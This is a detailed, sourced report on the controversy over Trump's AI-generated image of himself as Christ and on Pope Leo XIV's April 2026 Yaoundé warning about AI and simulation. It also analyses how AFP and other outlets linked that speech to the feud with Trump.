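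A few critics made both complaints. The Ancient Order of Hibernians, the largest organisation of Irish Catholics in the United States, said on Tuesday that the image had "amplified the offense" of the attack. It based its argument on the pope's title of Vicar of Christ, which means Christ's representative on earth, and said that a president who mocks that representative and then "cloaks himself in Christ's image" has left politics and committed desecration. According to the Latin Times, Greene wrote that Trump had attacked Leo for being "rightly against Trump's war in Iran" and had then posted a picture of himself "as if he were replacing Jesus".

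Other critics of the image did not object to Trump's attack on Leo. Matt Fradd, a Catholic podcaster, wrote in The Daily Wire that criticising a pope "falls within the bounds of political and public discourse", but that depicting oneself as Jesus is blasphemy. He asked Catholics to say a rosary for Trump "and all blasphemers". Basham agreed with Trump that Leo was weak on crime and foreign policy, according to a report reposted on longform.social, a weak source. Still, her view would not be unusual for a conservative Protestant, who has no religious reason to defer to the pope.

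The difference between the image and the attack on Leo matters for predictions about Catholic voters. The image could offend any Christian, including the evangelicals who are Trump's most loyal religious supporters. The attack on Leo was a more specifically Catholic grievance, but a Catholic who agreed with Trump about the war or immigration could accept it as ordinary political argument, as Fradd did.

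### Leo's replies of 13 April

Leo spoke to reporters a few hours after the attack, on a flight from Italy to Algeria at the start of an 11-day trip to four African countries. Popes usually walk down the aisle to greet journalists on such flights, and this time many of the journalists asked about Trump. Catholic News Service's *Following Trump's critical post, Pope Leo continues his plea for peace* describes his answers as unusually candid.

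Leo said that he had "no fear of the Trump administration" and would keep speaking against war. But he told an Italian television reporter that he was not a politician and had "no intention of getting into a debate" with Trump. He said his message was always to promote peace, "and I say this for all world leaders, not just him". He told the Associated Press that anyone who put his message "on the same plane" as what Trump had attempted had not understood the Gospel.

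Leo gave his sharpest answer when The New York Times asked whether he had seen the Truth Social post: "It's ironic -- the name of the site itself. Say no more." He did not explain the irony, but he evidently meant that a platform with "truth" in its name was carrying falsehoods. Leo had reason to think so, since Trump had just accused him of finding it acceptable for Iran to have a nuclear weapon.

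These replies concerned the attack. The image was probably still online when Leo spoke, but he did not mention it in any of the answers that Catholic News Service printed. His remark about Truth Social answered a question about Trump's written post, so it would be a mistake to read it as a comment on AI-generated pictures.

### Trump's case and his defenders

Trump refused to apologise to Leo, saying Leo was wrong. He told reporters that the pope opposed "what I'm doing with regard to Iran" and would not be happy with a nuclear-armed Iran. Part of this defence is reasonable, because Leo had urged citizens to lobby "congressmen" for peace, and a president may answer a religious leader who does that. Presidents had argued with popes before, over abortion, stem cell research and Trump's own border wall. But this does not excuse the false claim about nuclear weapons, or the suggestion that Leo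 owed his election to Trump.

The image had fewer defenders, and they disagreed about what it showed. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to Trump, dismissed it as a meme and told people to "chill out". The columnist Melanie Phillips argued in The Times of London on 14 April that it was "more likely a bit of pagan kitsch" about healing the world through American power. She noted that the robes were "indeterminate" and that a flag, the Statue of Liberty, eagles and fighter jets surrounded Trump. Julian Mann, a former Church of England vicar, quoted her with approval in Christian Today's *Trump's AI 'Jesus' blunder*. He thought that a president who knew more theology would have foreseen the comparison with Jesus, but that it probably never occurred to Trump.

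Phillips's reading has some support. Nick Adams's caption in February was about Trump healing the nation, and most of the objects in the background are patriotic. David Smith, a politics scholar at the University of Sydney, agreed that Trump was probably not claiming to be divine. Smith told SBS News that Trump "will post just about anything that glorifies himself" and had not realised that this picture would go too far. But the patriotic message depends on the religious one, since the picture shows America's recovery by casting its president as Christ the healer. Calling the image "pagan" would not reassure many of the critics either, because Christians would call a ruler with supernatural powers an idol.

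Franklin Graham, an evangelist who leads the charity Samaritan's Purse and has long supported Trump, made the fullest defence on 16 April. He did not believe that Trump would knowingly depict himself as Jesus, and he accepted the explanation that the picture showed Trump as a doctor. He wrote that it contained "no halo, no crosses, no angels", only soldiers, a nurse and patriotic symbols, and that Trump's enemies were making a fuss about nothing. The picture has no halo or crosses, but one of the figures in the clouds has wings, and Graham did not mention the robes, the glowing hand or the praying woman. Although he blamed Trump's enemies, many of the harshest critics were fellow evangelicals.

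After Trump explained himself, Stuckey wrote that she believed he had not thought the picture showed Jesus when he posted it, but that he still needed "more care and discernment".

### Vance's interview with Bryce Crawford

Vice President Vance was still defending the image more than four months later. In an April interview with Fox News, he had called it a misunderstood joke and advised the Vatican to "stick to matters of morality". The next day, in Athens, Georgia, he changed his approach to Leo, according to PBS. He said he welcomed the pope's comments because they invited conversation, but disputed Leo's statement that God does not hear the prayers of those who wage war.

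On 31 August the evangelical podcaster Bryce Crawford posted a YouTube interview with Vance, recorded at the vice president's home. It was a mostly friendly conversation about faith that lasted an hour and ten minutes, according to *Vance talks about the end times and the attempted assassination of Trump* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WGAU. But Crawford brought up the April image. *Evangelical puts Trump official through the wringer over insult to Christians* (Henderson, 2026) quotes him telling Vance, "I'm a Christian, I saw the photo — it made me upset."

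Vance denied that Trump meant to post a meme of himself as God. He said Trump "did not mean to, like, mock or mimic God", in remarks the Free Press Journal took from the Associated Press. He described the president as "a bit of a ballbuster" who likes to have a good time and was "trying to keep things light", and blamed the press for treating Trump's jokes as serious statements.

According to Hale, Vance also said that somebody had brought Trump the picture, and that Trump laughed and had it posted. Hale, a critic who writes a newsletter supporting Leo, paraphrases this part of the interview. It isn't clear whether Vance was present or heard the story from someone else. But the account matches what two anonymous advisers told Axios in April about Bill Pulte showing Trump the picture, and Vance had no obvious reason to invent it.

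If Vance is right, Trump looked at the image long enough to find it funny, which is further evidence against the doctor explanation. It does not show that Trump wanted to mock God, since someone can laugh at an absurdly flattering picture of himself as Christ without meaning any disrespect. This is the most charitable version of Vance's defence, but Burk and Hollyhand would still reject it, because they thought joking about such a comparison was itself the offence.

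In the same interview, Vance was much more suspicious of AI than of Trump's use of it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies and was uneasy about people turning to AI for marriage advice.

### Trump's later religious images

Trump posted another AI-generated picture of Jesus on Wednesday 15 April, two days after deleting the first. It was a screenshot of someone else's post, in which Jesus stands beside Trump with an arm around him. Mediaite's *Trump Posts Another AI-Generated Image of Jesus to Spite 'Radical Left Lunatics'* quotes the post, which refers to "satanic, demonic, child sacrificing monsters" and suggests that "God might be playing his Trump card". The wording resembles that of QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump is secretly fighting a ring of satanic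 child abusers. In his caption, Trump called the picture "quite nice" and said the "Radical Left Lunatics" might dislike it.

Trump's caption misdescribed the earlier backlash, in which his own supporters had been prominent. But the new picture avoided their main objection by showing Jesus as a separate figure, so Trump claimed Christ's support without taking Christ's place. Smith had told SBS News that Trump did not know the difference between saying that Jesus was looking after him and likening himself to Jesus. By Wednesday, Trump or whoever chose the picture had found one that suggested only the first. Graham praised it, writing that everyone needs Jesus' guidance.

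Religious pictures appeared again on Trump's account on Saturday 1 August, among a long run of AI-generated images. In one, he kisses a gold cross in front of an American flag. Raw Story's *Trump kisses gold Jesus as AI dump draws scorn* (2026) also calls the object a golden Jesus, so it may be a crucifix. Another image joins half of Trump's face to half of George Washington's under the words "250 YEARS: IN GOD WE TRUST", for the anniversary of American independence. The rest were mostly secular, including Trump as Elvis Presley and a map of Venezuela as the 51st state. Critics online mocked the images, and one wrote that Trump really worshipped gold, but he kept posting.

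The deletion therefore looks like a limited retreat. Trump deleted only the picture that his allies had called blasphemous, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said this came after he told Trump how people were taking it. Trump did not apologise or give up religious AI images, and his AI posts became far more frequent in May. But the pictures of 15 April and 1 August show him as Christ's companion or worshipper, and neither seems to have caused a comparable backlash among conservative Christians.

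## What the pope said about AI in Yaoundé

Leo warned about AI on Friday 17 April, four days after Trump deleted the April image and halfway through the African trip. That morning he had celebrated Mass for about 120,000 people at a stadium in Douala, Cameroon. He then flew back to Yaoundé, the capital, to meet students and staff at the Catholic University of Central Africa.

### The university and the address

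The region's Catholic bishops founded the university in 1989. It has grown from 135 students to more than 8,000 on over ten campuses, as O'Reilly (2026) reported in *Pope calls for curbing corruption through education*. CCR Nigeria's *'Form Leaders Dedicated to Serving the Common Good', Pope Leo XIV*, a repost of the Vatican's news story, adds that the university serves six countries.

According to Amabo's *Catholic University* (2026), Leo first stopped at the campus entrance to inaugurate a statue of St Augustine, the North African bishop whose rule Leo's religious order follows. The rector, Thomas Bienvenu Tchoungui, welcomed him, and several people gave testimonies between musical interludes before Leo spoke.

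The Holy See's press office published the address in English on its page for the event, *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2026). The address has 16 paragraphs after the greeting, and two of them, roughly an eighth of the words, are about AI.

Leo began by describing a university's purpose as a shared search for truth. He quoted John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English cardinal who wrote *The Idea of a University*, and argued that faith helps scientists by keeping them open to a reality larger than their own formulas. He then turned to conscience, where he thought moral judgement forms. He said no society can flourish without "upright consciences, formed in the truth". He also said people in Cameroon and elsewhere were casually approving of practices they once thought unacceptable, but he did not name the practices.

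After the passages on mining and AI, the pope called the wish to leave Cameroon understandable but asked students to use their knowledge for their fellow citizens. He told the professors that Africa must be free of "the scourge of corruption" and that young people learn honesty from their teachers' example. He ended by recommending humility to everyone present.

The address covered many topics, and reporters led with different ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope urges Africa's youth to resist dual temptations of migration and corruption* (2026), an Associated Press story, led with migration and corruption. Spuntoni (2026), in *Leone XIV in Camerun*, called the address one of the most profound of the trip and summarised it without mentioning AI. Mares led with AI in *Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing 'our very relationship with truth'*.

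The AI passage is short but supports the main argument of the address. Just before it, Leo said that without a demanding education, people mistake passive adaptation for competence and "the loss of freedom for progress". He said this was especially true now that AI systems were spreading. Straight after the passage, he said that this was "precisely" where a Catholic university had its greatest responsibility. Leo therefore treated AI as a reason to teach judgement as well as technical skills.

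### From persuasion to violence

Leo said that a great historical change like AI calls for a "humanistic formation" as well as technical competence. Such an education would reveal "the logic behind economics, embedded biases and forms of power" that shape how people see reality. A Croatian translation, *Susret sa sveučilišnim svijetom* (2026), has "economic logics", which is clearer than the English and suggests the commercial reasoning behind a product. For example, a student who gets an answer from a chatbot should be able to ask how the company behind it makes money and whose writing the chatbot learned from.

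He described digital environments as "structured to persuade", meaning they are designed to get users to do something, such as stay longer or buy a product. For example, a video app might choose each new clip based on what has kept similar viewers watching.

Leo argued that these environments optimise interaction until "a real encounter" becomes superfluous. For example, a student stuck on an assignment at midnight might ask a chatbot, which replies at once, instead of a classmate, who might be slow, disagree, or need help with something else. Leo said that what gets lost is "the otherness of persons in the flesh", meaning that other people have bodies, needs and opinions of their own, which nobody can adjust to taste. Without that, he said, relationships become "functional responses". He told the students, "Dear friends, you, however, are real persons!"

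Leo next discussed simulation, by which he means digital substitutes for real people and direct experience. When simulation becomes the norm, he said, "it weakens the human capacity for discernment", which in Catholic usage means careful judgement about what is true and right. Discernment is easier for people who can check a claim against their own experience. For example, someone who often visits a neighbouring town can tell when a rumour about it is absurd, but someone who knows the town only from online videos can compare the rumour only with more videos.

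Leo said that social bonds then turn into "self-referential circuits" and people live in bubbles "impermeable to one another". A group chat can work like this if its members keep forwarding the same few posts and treat the repetition as confirmation.

Leo said that people in these bubbles feel threatened by anyone who is different and lose the habit of meeting and talking to them. "In this way," he said, "polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread." Cameroon's own conflict could illustrate this, although he did not use it as an example in Yaoundé. Separatists in the country's English-speaking regions have been fighting the mainly French-speaking state since 2017. The day before he spoke in Yaoundé, Leo had attended a peace meeting in Bamenda, a city in one of those regions. A student in Yaoundé who sees English-speaking Cameroonians only in videos of the fighting may come to fear all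 of them.

He added that the danger went beyond "the risk of error" to "a transformation in our very relationship with truth". A person who believes something false can still correct the mistake if they listen to others and look at the evidence. Leo worried that people would lose that habit. If he is right, labelling every AI-generated image would prevent some errors but not solve the larger problem.

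Leo gave no evidence for this chain of causes. It is plausible that designers build digital products to persuade and that chatbots sometimes replace conversations, but less clear that this replacement isolates people. Someone who uses a chatbot at midnight may still see friends the next day, and digital tools can introduce people to strangers they would never otherwise meet. Closed and hostile communities are also much older than computers, so simulation cannot be the only cause of the violence he described.

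He also moved from "artificial intelligence systems" to "digital environments" without distinguishing them. His point about replacing real encounters best fits chatbots, and his point about bubbles best fits social media feeds, but he named neither.

In the pope's account, isolation leads to violence even if nobody intends it. He did not mention fake pictures or politicians who use AI, and the closest he came was the general phrase "forms of power". Several paragraphs before he mentioned AI, he described a general loss of spiritual and ethical direction and said that many people were prisoners of individualism, "superficiality and hypocrisy". The Italian that Spuntoni quoted has *apparenza*, or appearance, where the English has "superficiality", and this might sound more like a remark about images if read without that context.

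He had been much more direct in Bamenda, where he said "Woe to those who manipulate religion and the very name of God" for military, economic or political gain, according to the Vatican's text (2026). The Yaoundé address contains no similar condemnation and does not mention the misuse of religious images.

### The damage from mining

Just before he turned to AI, Leo spoke about the physical harm caused by digital technology. He told young African Catholics not to be afraid of "new things" and said the university could train "pioneers of a new humanism" for the digital revolution. The phrase "new things" recalls *Rerum Novarum* (Latin for "of new things"), Pope Leo XIII's 1891 response to the industrial revolution. Leo XIV chose his papal name partly because of that document and has compared AI to the industrial revolution.

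The pope said Africa knows the attractions of the digital revolution but also its "darker side", the "environmental and social devastation" that comes from the pursuit of raw materials and rare earths. He told his audience not to "look the other way". Rare earths are 17 metals used widely in electronics, including in the strong magnets in some motors and computer drives.

This argument is separate from the one about simulation, because mining can poison a river or drive a family from its land even if nobody there uses a chatbot. Leo returned to the subject briefly in the AI passage, saying that creation itself has "a body, a breath, a life" that people should protect.

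As an example, Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported in Channels TV's *Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel 'Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence'* (2026) that the Democratic Republic of Congo produced more than three quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024. Competition for cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan has fuelled violence in the east of the country for three decades. Cobalt is not a rare earth, but it is among the raw materials Leo meant. He did not mention Congo or any particular metal, and he was speaking about digital technology in general.

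AFP also linked his remark about corruption to mining, describing the remark as an attack on an industry from which foreign powers profit at the expense of local people. The full text does not support this, because the remark comes seven paragraphs after the passage on mining, in advice to professors about the example they should set.

### The sentence AFP quoted

AFP also quoted a sentence on AI that is missing from the Holy See's English text. In eNCA's version of the AFP story, *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post*, Leo says the challenge of these systems is greater than it appears, involving not only the use of new technologies but also "the gradual replacement of reality by its simulation". The Channels TV version, which seems to be earlier, has the same sentence.

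The sentence would fit between the two official paragraphs on AI. "These systems" would refer to the AI systems in the first paragraph, and "its simulation" would lead into the opening of the second, "When simulation becomes the norm". Several of AFP's other quotations match the official English almost exactly, so its reporters were probably working from a Holy See text. But in the Channels TV version, Leo says that Africa "needs to be freed" from corruption, while the official text has "must be freed".

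These details suggest AFP had an advance copy with slightly different wording. Leo may have skipped the sentence when he spoke, or an editor or translator may have left it out of the published English. A reporter could also have mistaken a paraphrase for a quotation, but the close fit makes this less likely.

The Croatian translation does not contain the sentence either, but this is weak evidence because the translation is abridged and also omits Leo's remarks about bubbles and feeling threatened by people who are different. The Vatican's *Speeches 2026 April* (2026) lists the address in eight languages, including French. The French text and a recording are the best way to check whether Leo said the sentence, but the discrepancy is still unresolved.

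In the official text of the pope's speech, "simulation" follows a passage about digital interaction replacing human company. "The gradual replacement of reality by its simulation" therefore refers more naturally to artificial relationships, though the phrase alone could easily describe a realistic fake picture.

AFP also skipped the four sentences between the disputed sentence and "In this way, polarisation, conflict, fear and violence spread." In the official text, those sentences explain how simulation weakens judgement and isolates people. Without them, "in this way" seems to mean that false versions of reality lead directly to violence. The opening of the Channels TV version went further, reporting that Leo had warned against "the use of AI to fan" polarisation and conflict. That wording suggests that someone is deliberately stirring up trouble, which Leo did not describe.

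### Leo's earlier statements on AI

Leo had made several of the same points before Trump posted the April image. Catholic News Service reported that, in a 2025 message to AI experts and executives, he said access to vast amounts of data was not the same as intelligence. He argued that intelligence is uniquely human and requires openness to truth, goodness and the real meaning of life.

His message to the United Nations' AI for Good summit the same year was closer to his remarks in Yaoundé about real encounters. The summary in Vatican City State's *Message de Sa Sainteté Léon XIV au Sommet mondial « AI for Good »* (2025) praises AI's speed and efficiency at complex tasks but adds that AI cannot replace human beings in making moral judgements or forming genuine relationships. It also expresses hope that people will use AI to build "bridges of dialogue", the opposite of the bubbles he later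 described.

On 5 December 2025, Leo addressed a conference on AI and "care of our common home", a papal phrase for protecting the environment. He brought the two subjects together again in Yaoundé. In *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025), he spoke about young people and the search for truth, and he rejected the idea that AI's path is inevitable. This helps explain why he gave universities so much responsibility in Yaoundé. If people can still influence how AI develops, it matters how future engineers and officials learn to think.

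The closest precedent was his January 2026 message for World Communications Day, the Catholic Church's annual day devoted to the media. He argued that systems imitating human faces and voices interfere with relationships between people. He also criticised social media algorithms for enclosing users in bubbles of easy agreement and outrage, which he said weakened critical thinking and increased polarisation. He had therefore made the main points of his Yaoundé argument more than two months before the April image.

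Leo returned to the subject of truth four days after Yaoundé, when he opened a university campus named after him in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. In *Meeting with the World of Culture* (2026), he used the biblical tree of knowledge to criticise an intelligence that tries to twist reality "for its own purposes". Truth, he said, is "not fabricated, not manipulated nor possessed like a trophy". He was talking about the human desire for knowledge and the pride that can distort it, and he did not mention AI, though his words might seem to fit AI-generated pictures even better than the Yaoundé address does.

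### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo made his longest statement on AI a month later in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and among the most authoritative papal documents. Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it on 25 May.

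A French edition, *Magnifica humanitas, texte intégral de l'encyclique de Léon XIV* (2026), gives the encyclical's length as 250 paragraphs and almost 40,000 words, more than 20 times as long as the Yaoundé address. Much of the work on the encyclical had almost certainly begun before Trump posted the April image, because Leo signed it only 33 days after the post.

The passage on education in *Magnifica humanitas* develops what Leo XIV had said in Yaoundé about judgement. He wrote that learning takes time and requires contact with reality "beyond appearances", and that getting an answer or a summary quickly and easily may extinguish the desire to ask questions. He cited Plato on how long it takes to learn the deepest and most important things.

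In Yaoundé, Leo had blamed simulation for weakening judgement. Here he was concerned with speed and convenience, which can affect even someone with plenty of friends. A student who asks for a summary of every book may never discover the questions those books would have raised. His advice was more practical than the "humanistic formation" he recommended in Yaoundé. He said that teaching people to use AI should include teaching them when and why not to use it.

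The encyclical is also more specific about power. In Yaoundé, Leo had referred only to "forms of power that shape our perception of reality". Olivo (2026), in *León XIV desafía a los gigantes de la inteligencia artificial*, quotes his warning in the encyclical that whoever controls the platforms can influence the collective imagination and make a particular vision of reality seem desirable. The passage resembles his earlier remark about digital environments "structured to persuade", but it identifies who can do the persuading.

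Olivo presented the encyclical as a challenge to the giants of the AI industry. The warning about platforms could also apply to Trump, whose media company owns Truth Social, but it does not single out political leaders. That warning is about control over what people see and want, and neither it nor the passage on education discusses manipulated images.

Leo also asked everyone to stop building yet another Babel. In the Book of Genesis, people with a single language try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. They end up unable to understand one another, like the people in the bubbles Leo described in his Yaoundé address. But the builders' mistake is excessive ambition, while the people in the bubbles have become isolated almost without noticing.

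Leo attended the presentation of the encyclical in the Vatican's Synod Hall and thanked the speakers for sharing their expertise. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he said he was given hope by the willingness of people who disagreed to listen to each other.

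## Whether the speech was aimed at Trump

The claim that Leo's AI warning was a reply to Trump came mainly from the French news agency AFP. AFP published at least two versions of a story about the Yaoundé speech, which outlets in Africa and Asia reprinted. Neither version quotes Leo or anyone at the Vatican connecting the speech with the April image. Readers got the connection from the headline and from the facts AFP placed side by side.

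### How AFP made the link

One version ran under the headline "Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post". "After" is accurate, since Trump had posted the image five days earlier, but in a headline it also suggests that the post prompted the speech. "Abuse" implies that someone abused AI, and Trump is the only person the headline mentions besides the pope.

The Pakistani broadcaster Aaj published a long version of the AFP story that eNCA carried. It opens with the AI warning and describes Leo's trip as "marked by his ongoing spat" with Trump. The second paragraph says that Leo had urged caution about AI several times since his election, but that "his latest warning comes as Trump faces a backlash" over the image. Strictly, "comes as" means only that the warning and the backlash happened at about the same time.

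AFP also linked the speech to Trump through its passage on mining. It reported that Leo condemned the damage from extracting rare earths, which AFP called "a cornerstone of the Trump administration's approach to Africa". Leo did not say who was pursuing these materials. In its next paragraph, AFP named China as the leading foreign power profiting from African mining. Leo's words could therefore apply to several governments and many companies, and AFP gave no reason to think he had Trump's policy particularly in mind.

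The story does say that Leo gave his speeches in Africa "without mentioning Trump or Biya by name". Paul Biya, Cameroon's 93-year-old president, has ruled since 1982. His security forces violently suppressed protests against his re-election in October 2025, and the authorities have acknowledged dozens of deaths. Two days before the Yaoundé speech, Leo urged the country's leaders, with Biya listening, to root out corruption and abuses committed in the name of order. If Leo's remarks about power were aimed at someone he didn't name, Biya is at least as plausible a target as Trump.

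AFP used the concession to introduce a claim that the speeches were "unusually pointed". This makes the theory that Leo was aiming at Trump hard to disprove, because even leaving Trump out would count as veiled criticism. The concession came late in the story. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK ran a shorter version than eNCA did, keeping the headline and the paragraph about the image but cutting the concession and the mining passage. RTHK probably cut them for length, since editors often shorten agency stories from the end.

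In the other version, which Channels TV carried, Leo warns against "the use of AI to fan" conflict. This wording implies that someone wants conflict and has chosen AI as the means, whereas Leo described a process that can happen without such a person. A few lines later, AFP wrote that Trump faced "increasing scrutiny over his use of AI", so readers could easily assume that he was the person meant. AFP also described a "glowing halo" in the April image, but the image has no halo.

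### What other outlets led with

Many headlines that mention Trump or the misuse of AI came from AFP's copy, so they are not independent readings of the speech. The Philippine Daily Inquirer used the same headline and almost the same opening as eNCA. The Sun Malaysia's *Pope warns AI risks conflict and violence amid Trump feud* reworded the story and mistakenly called Trump the "former" president. In Kenya, The Standard's *Pope condemns use of AI to fuel conflict, fear* (2026) repeated the phrase "use of AI to fan".

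News Central TV's *Pope Warns of AI Risks, Mining Impact* strayed furthest from the text of the speech. It reported that Leo argued AI "is increasingly being used to fuel" polarisation, fear and conflict, but Leo did not say that people were already misusing AI this way. The article's opening does not mention Trump, so the misreading could spread without the feud between him and Leo.

The Associated Press led its story with migration and corruption. The full version, which Newsday (2026) carried, discusses AI only in the last few paragraphs and never mentions Trump. The agency's summary kept Leo's description of a gradual process and did not suggest that anyone was using AI to cause conflict. The agency was not avoiding the feud, since it had connected another of Leo's speeches with the American war on Iran the day before.

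Catholic outlets also left Trump out of their openings. Mares, writing for OSV News from Yaoundé, led with AI's threat to people's relationship with truth. She reported that the crowd cheered and applauded when Leo called corruption a "scourge". National Catholic Register's *Pope Tells Catholic University Students in Cameroon to ‘Search for Truth’* (2026) began with faith and study, and Aleteia (2026) with the formation of free consciences. National Catholic Reporter (2026) presented the AI passage as a warning about the erosion of human relationships.

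| Source | Headline | Subject of the opening | Trump in headline or opening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNCA (AFP) | "Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post" | AI, conflict and the feud | Both |
| Channels TV (AFP) | "Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel 'Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence'" | Use of AI to fan conflict; rare earths | Neither, but soon after |
| The Sun Malaysia | "Pope warns AI risks conflict and violence amid Trump feud" | AI, conflict and the feud | Both |
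| News Central TV | "Pope Warns of AI Risks, Mining Impact" | Costs of the digital boom | Neither |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (AP) | "Pope urges Africa's youth to resist dual temptations of migration and corruption in Cameroon" | Migration and corruption | Neither |
| Mares (OSV News) | "Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing 'our very relationship with truth'" | AI and truth | Neither |
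| National Catholic Register | "Pope Tells Catholic University Students in Cameroon to 'Search for Truth'" | Faith and study | Neither |

After the feud faded from the news, the passage was easier to read as a general statement. *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026), published in mid-May by Brookings, a Washington research institute, quoted the words about polarisation and violence as a warning about AI.

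### The Bamenda speech and Trump's reply

The roughly 70 reporters on the papal plane had spent the week listening for references to Trump in everything Leo said. *A dispatch from inside the Vatican bubble during a remarkable exchange*, an Associated Press account published by Religion News Service, describes them waking each morning to new criticism from Washington and wondering, "Will Leo bite?" On Tuesday 14 April he stayed at the front of the plane, which disappointed their hopes of "another Trump vs. Leo news cycle". On Wednesday he talked about his visit to Algeria and took no questions. He spoke only in English, "perhaps tellingly" in the reporter's view.

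Reuters covered his first speech in Cameroon the same way, under the headline *Pope, attacked again by Trump, tells Cameroon 'rich and powerful' threaten peace* (McElwee, 2026). On Thursday 16 April, Leo then spoke in Bamenda, in the part of the country where separatists are fighting the government. Winfield and Akua (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV*, cite an International Crisis Group estimate that the conflict has killed more than 6,000 people and displaced over 600,000. The separatists had announced a three-day pause in fighting so that the pope could travel safely.

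At the meeting in St Joseph's Cathedral, a traditional chief, a Presbyterian leader, an imam and a Catholic nun represented an interfaith movement to end the war. Leo XIV thanked the women who care for people traumatised by the violence, then condemned the "masters of war" for ignoring how long it takes to rebuild what they destroy. He said those who rob the land of its resources usually spend much of the profit on weapons. "The world is being ravaged by a handful of tyrants," he said, but "a multitude of supportive brothers and sisters" holds it together.

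Much of what Leo said was about Cameroon, and he used the words "your land" when describing the theft of resources. National Catholic Reporter noted that he spoke in English and referred to dollars. Neither is strong evidence that he meant Trump, because Bamenda is Cameroon's largest English-speaking city and the arms trade commonly uses dollars.

Leo's condemnation of people who "manipulate religion and the very name of God" is harder to explain by Cameroon's conflict, which is mainly about language, political power and the legacy of British and French rule. Leo repeated the imam's thanks to God that it had not become a religious war. Winfield and Akua connected the line with US officials' religious justifications for the war on Iran, a subject Leo had been addressing for weeks. Their inference is reasonable, but he could also have been warning Cameroonians not to let their own war become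 religious.

Other reports included Trump from the start. In *Pope Leo excoriates 'tyrants' waging war instead of peace*, Shelton (2026) wrote for the German broadcaster DW that Leo had stepped up his criticism of violence, "angering US President Trump".

Trump spoke to reporters that afternoon as he left the White House for Las Vegas. *Trump defends his criticism of Pope Leo* (Deliso, 2026) reports that when asked about the Bamenda remarks, he said it would be "nice" if the pope did not say that. He said he had a right to disagree with Leo, and repeated the false claim that Leo had said Iran could have a nuclear weapon. He also said he did not think a meeting between them was necessary.

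Trump's most widely quoted remark was about Iran. In The Manila Times' *Trump says pope must understand 'nasty world'* (2026), he said Iran had killed more than 42,000 unarmed protesters and that the pope "has to understand" this: "This is the real world, it's a nasty world." The newspaper described him as more conciliatory than earlier in the week. He denied fighting with Leo and, according to PBS News' *Trump says the pope has to understand* (2026), said he was sure Leo was "a great guy".

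AFP reported the next day that Trump made the "nasty world" remark "shortly after" Leo denounced the tyrants. The timing is accurate, but the wording makes the remark look like a direct retort. It was evening in Cameroon when Trump spoke, so Leo's next major appearances were Friday's Mass in Douala and the university meeting in Yaoundé. Reporters who had just covered a speech and what looked like a reply were ready to hear Leo's next remarks as an answer to Trump.

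### Leo's denial on 18 April

Leo tried to correct this account on 18 April, the day after the Yaoundé speech, on his flight from Cameroon to Angola. He said "a certain narrative" about the trip had "not been accurate in all of its aspects", and traced it to the political situation that arose when the US president commented on him on the first day. He said much of what journalists had written since then was "more commentary on commentary". *Pope Leo* (Hattrup, 2026) reprints the Vatican's full text of his remarks.

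Leo said his talk at the peace meeting in Bamenda "was prepared two weeks ago, well before the President ever commented on myself". He said people had nevertheless treated it as an attempt to debate Trump again, "which is not in my interest at all".

Two weeks before the flight was about 4 April, three days before Trump threatened Iranian civilisation and eight days before he attacked Leo. If the date is right, the Bamenda speech cannot have begun as a reply to either post. But the war on Iran was already five weeks old, and on Palm Sunday Leo had criticised religious arguments for war. We cannot tell from the date whether he counted Trump among the tyrants.

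News reports made the denial broader than Leo's words. In Dawn's *Pope Leo downplays feud with Trump, says ‘not in my interest’*, a Reuters story, he says that the remark about tyrants was "not aimed at Trump". In the Vatican's text, he says only that he prepared it before Trump's comments and did not want a debate. Catholic News Service's *Peace appeals in Africa were not aimed at Trump, pope says* reports him as saying that he prepared his speeches for both Algeria and Cameroon beforehand and meant them for local people and for leaders in general. Hattrup's headline also refers to "speeches", although Leo gave the timing of only one.

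Leo did not mention the AI warning. He brought up the Catholic University only to praise its new monument, which shows St Augustine at the centre of a map of Africa. The phrase "just one little example" suggests that he had other misread speeches in mind, and the AFP headline about Yaoundé was less than a day old. The denial could therefore implicitly cover the AI speech, but he never said so.

Vice President Vance welcomed the statement on X, writing that he was "grateful to Pope Leo for saying this" (Lamb, *Pope Leo addresses spat with Trump, says ‘debate’ is not focus*). He blamed a media narrative that "constantly gins up conflict", but admitted that there had been real disagreements. He wrote that Leo would inevitably give his opinion on moral issues, and that the administration had to apply moral principles "in a messy world".

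Vance was friendlier here than earlier in the week, when he told Leo to "be careful" in speaking about theology. Leo had said the press misread him, but Vance left out Leo's claim that this happened because Trump had attacked him. Lamb called the clash unprecedented, "albeit largely one-sided".

### The flights of 21 and 23 April

Leo had two more chances to discuss the matter on the way home. On 21 April, flying from Angola to Equatorial Guinea, he paid tribute to Pope Francis on the first anniversary of his death and answered three questions from Angolan journalists. They asked about education and health care, appointing a new cardinal, and whether Angola would get more dioceses, and nobody mentioned AI or Trump.

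Leo held the longer press conference on 23 April, on the flight back to Rome. In Vatican News' transcript, the first journalist recalled the "handful of tyrants" and asked about regime change in Iran. The other four asked about migration, meetings with authoritarian leaders, blessings for same-sex couples and executions in Iran. Nobody asked Leo about AI, simulation or the April image, and he did not bring them up.

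His silence is weak evidence because he was answering other people's questions. Their questions are slightly better evidence. Five of the journalists who had followed the whole trip got to question him, and none tried to find out whether the AI speech had been about Trump. They may have had more urgent subjects to ask about, because negotiations between the United States and Iran were in disarray.

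Leo did return to mining, saying that many people see Africa as a place to extract minerals and "take its wealth for the benefit of other countries". He was answering a question about migration to Spain and did not name any country, so the remark fits a general complaint about rich countries better than an attack on Trump's policy.

### Whether Leo wrote the AI passage in response to the image

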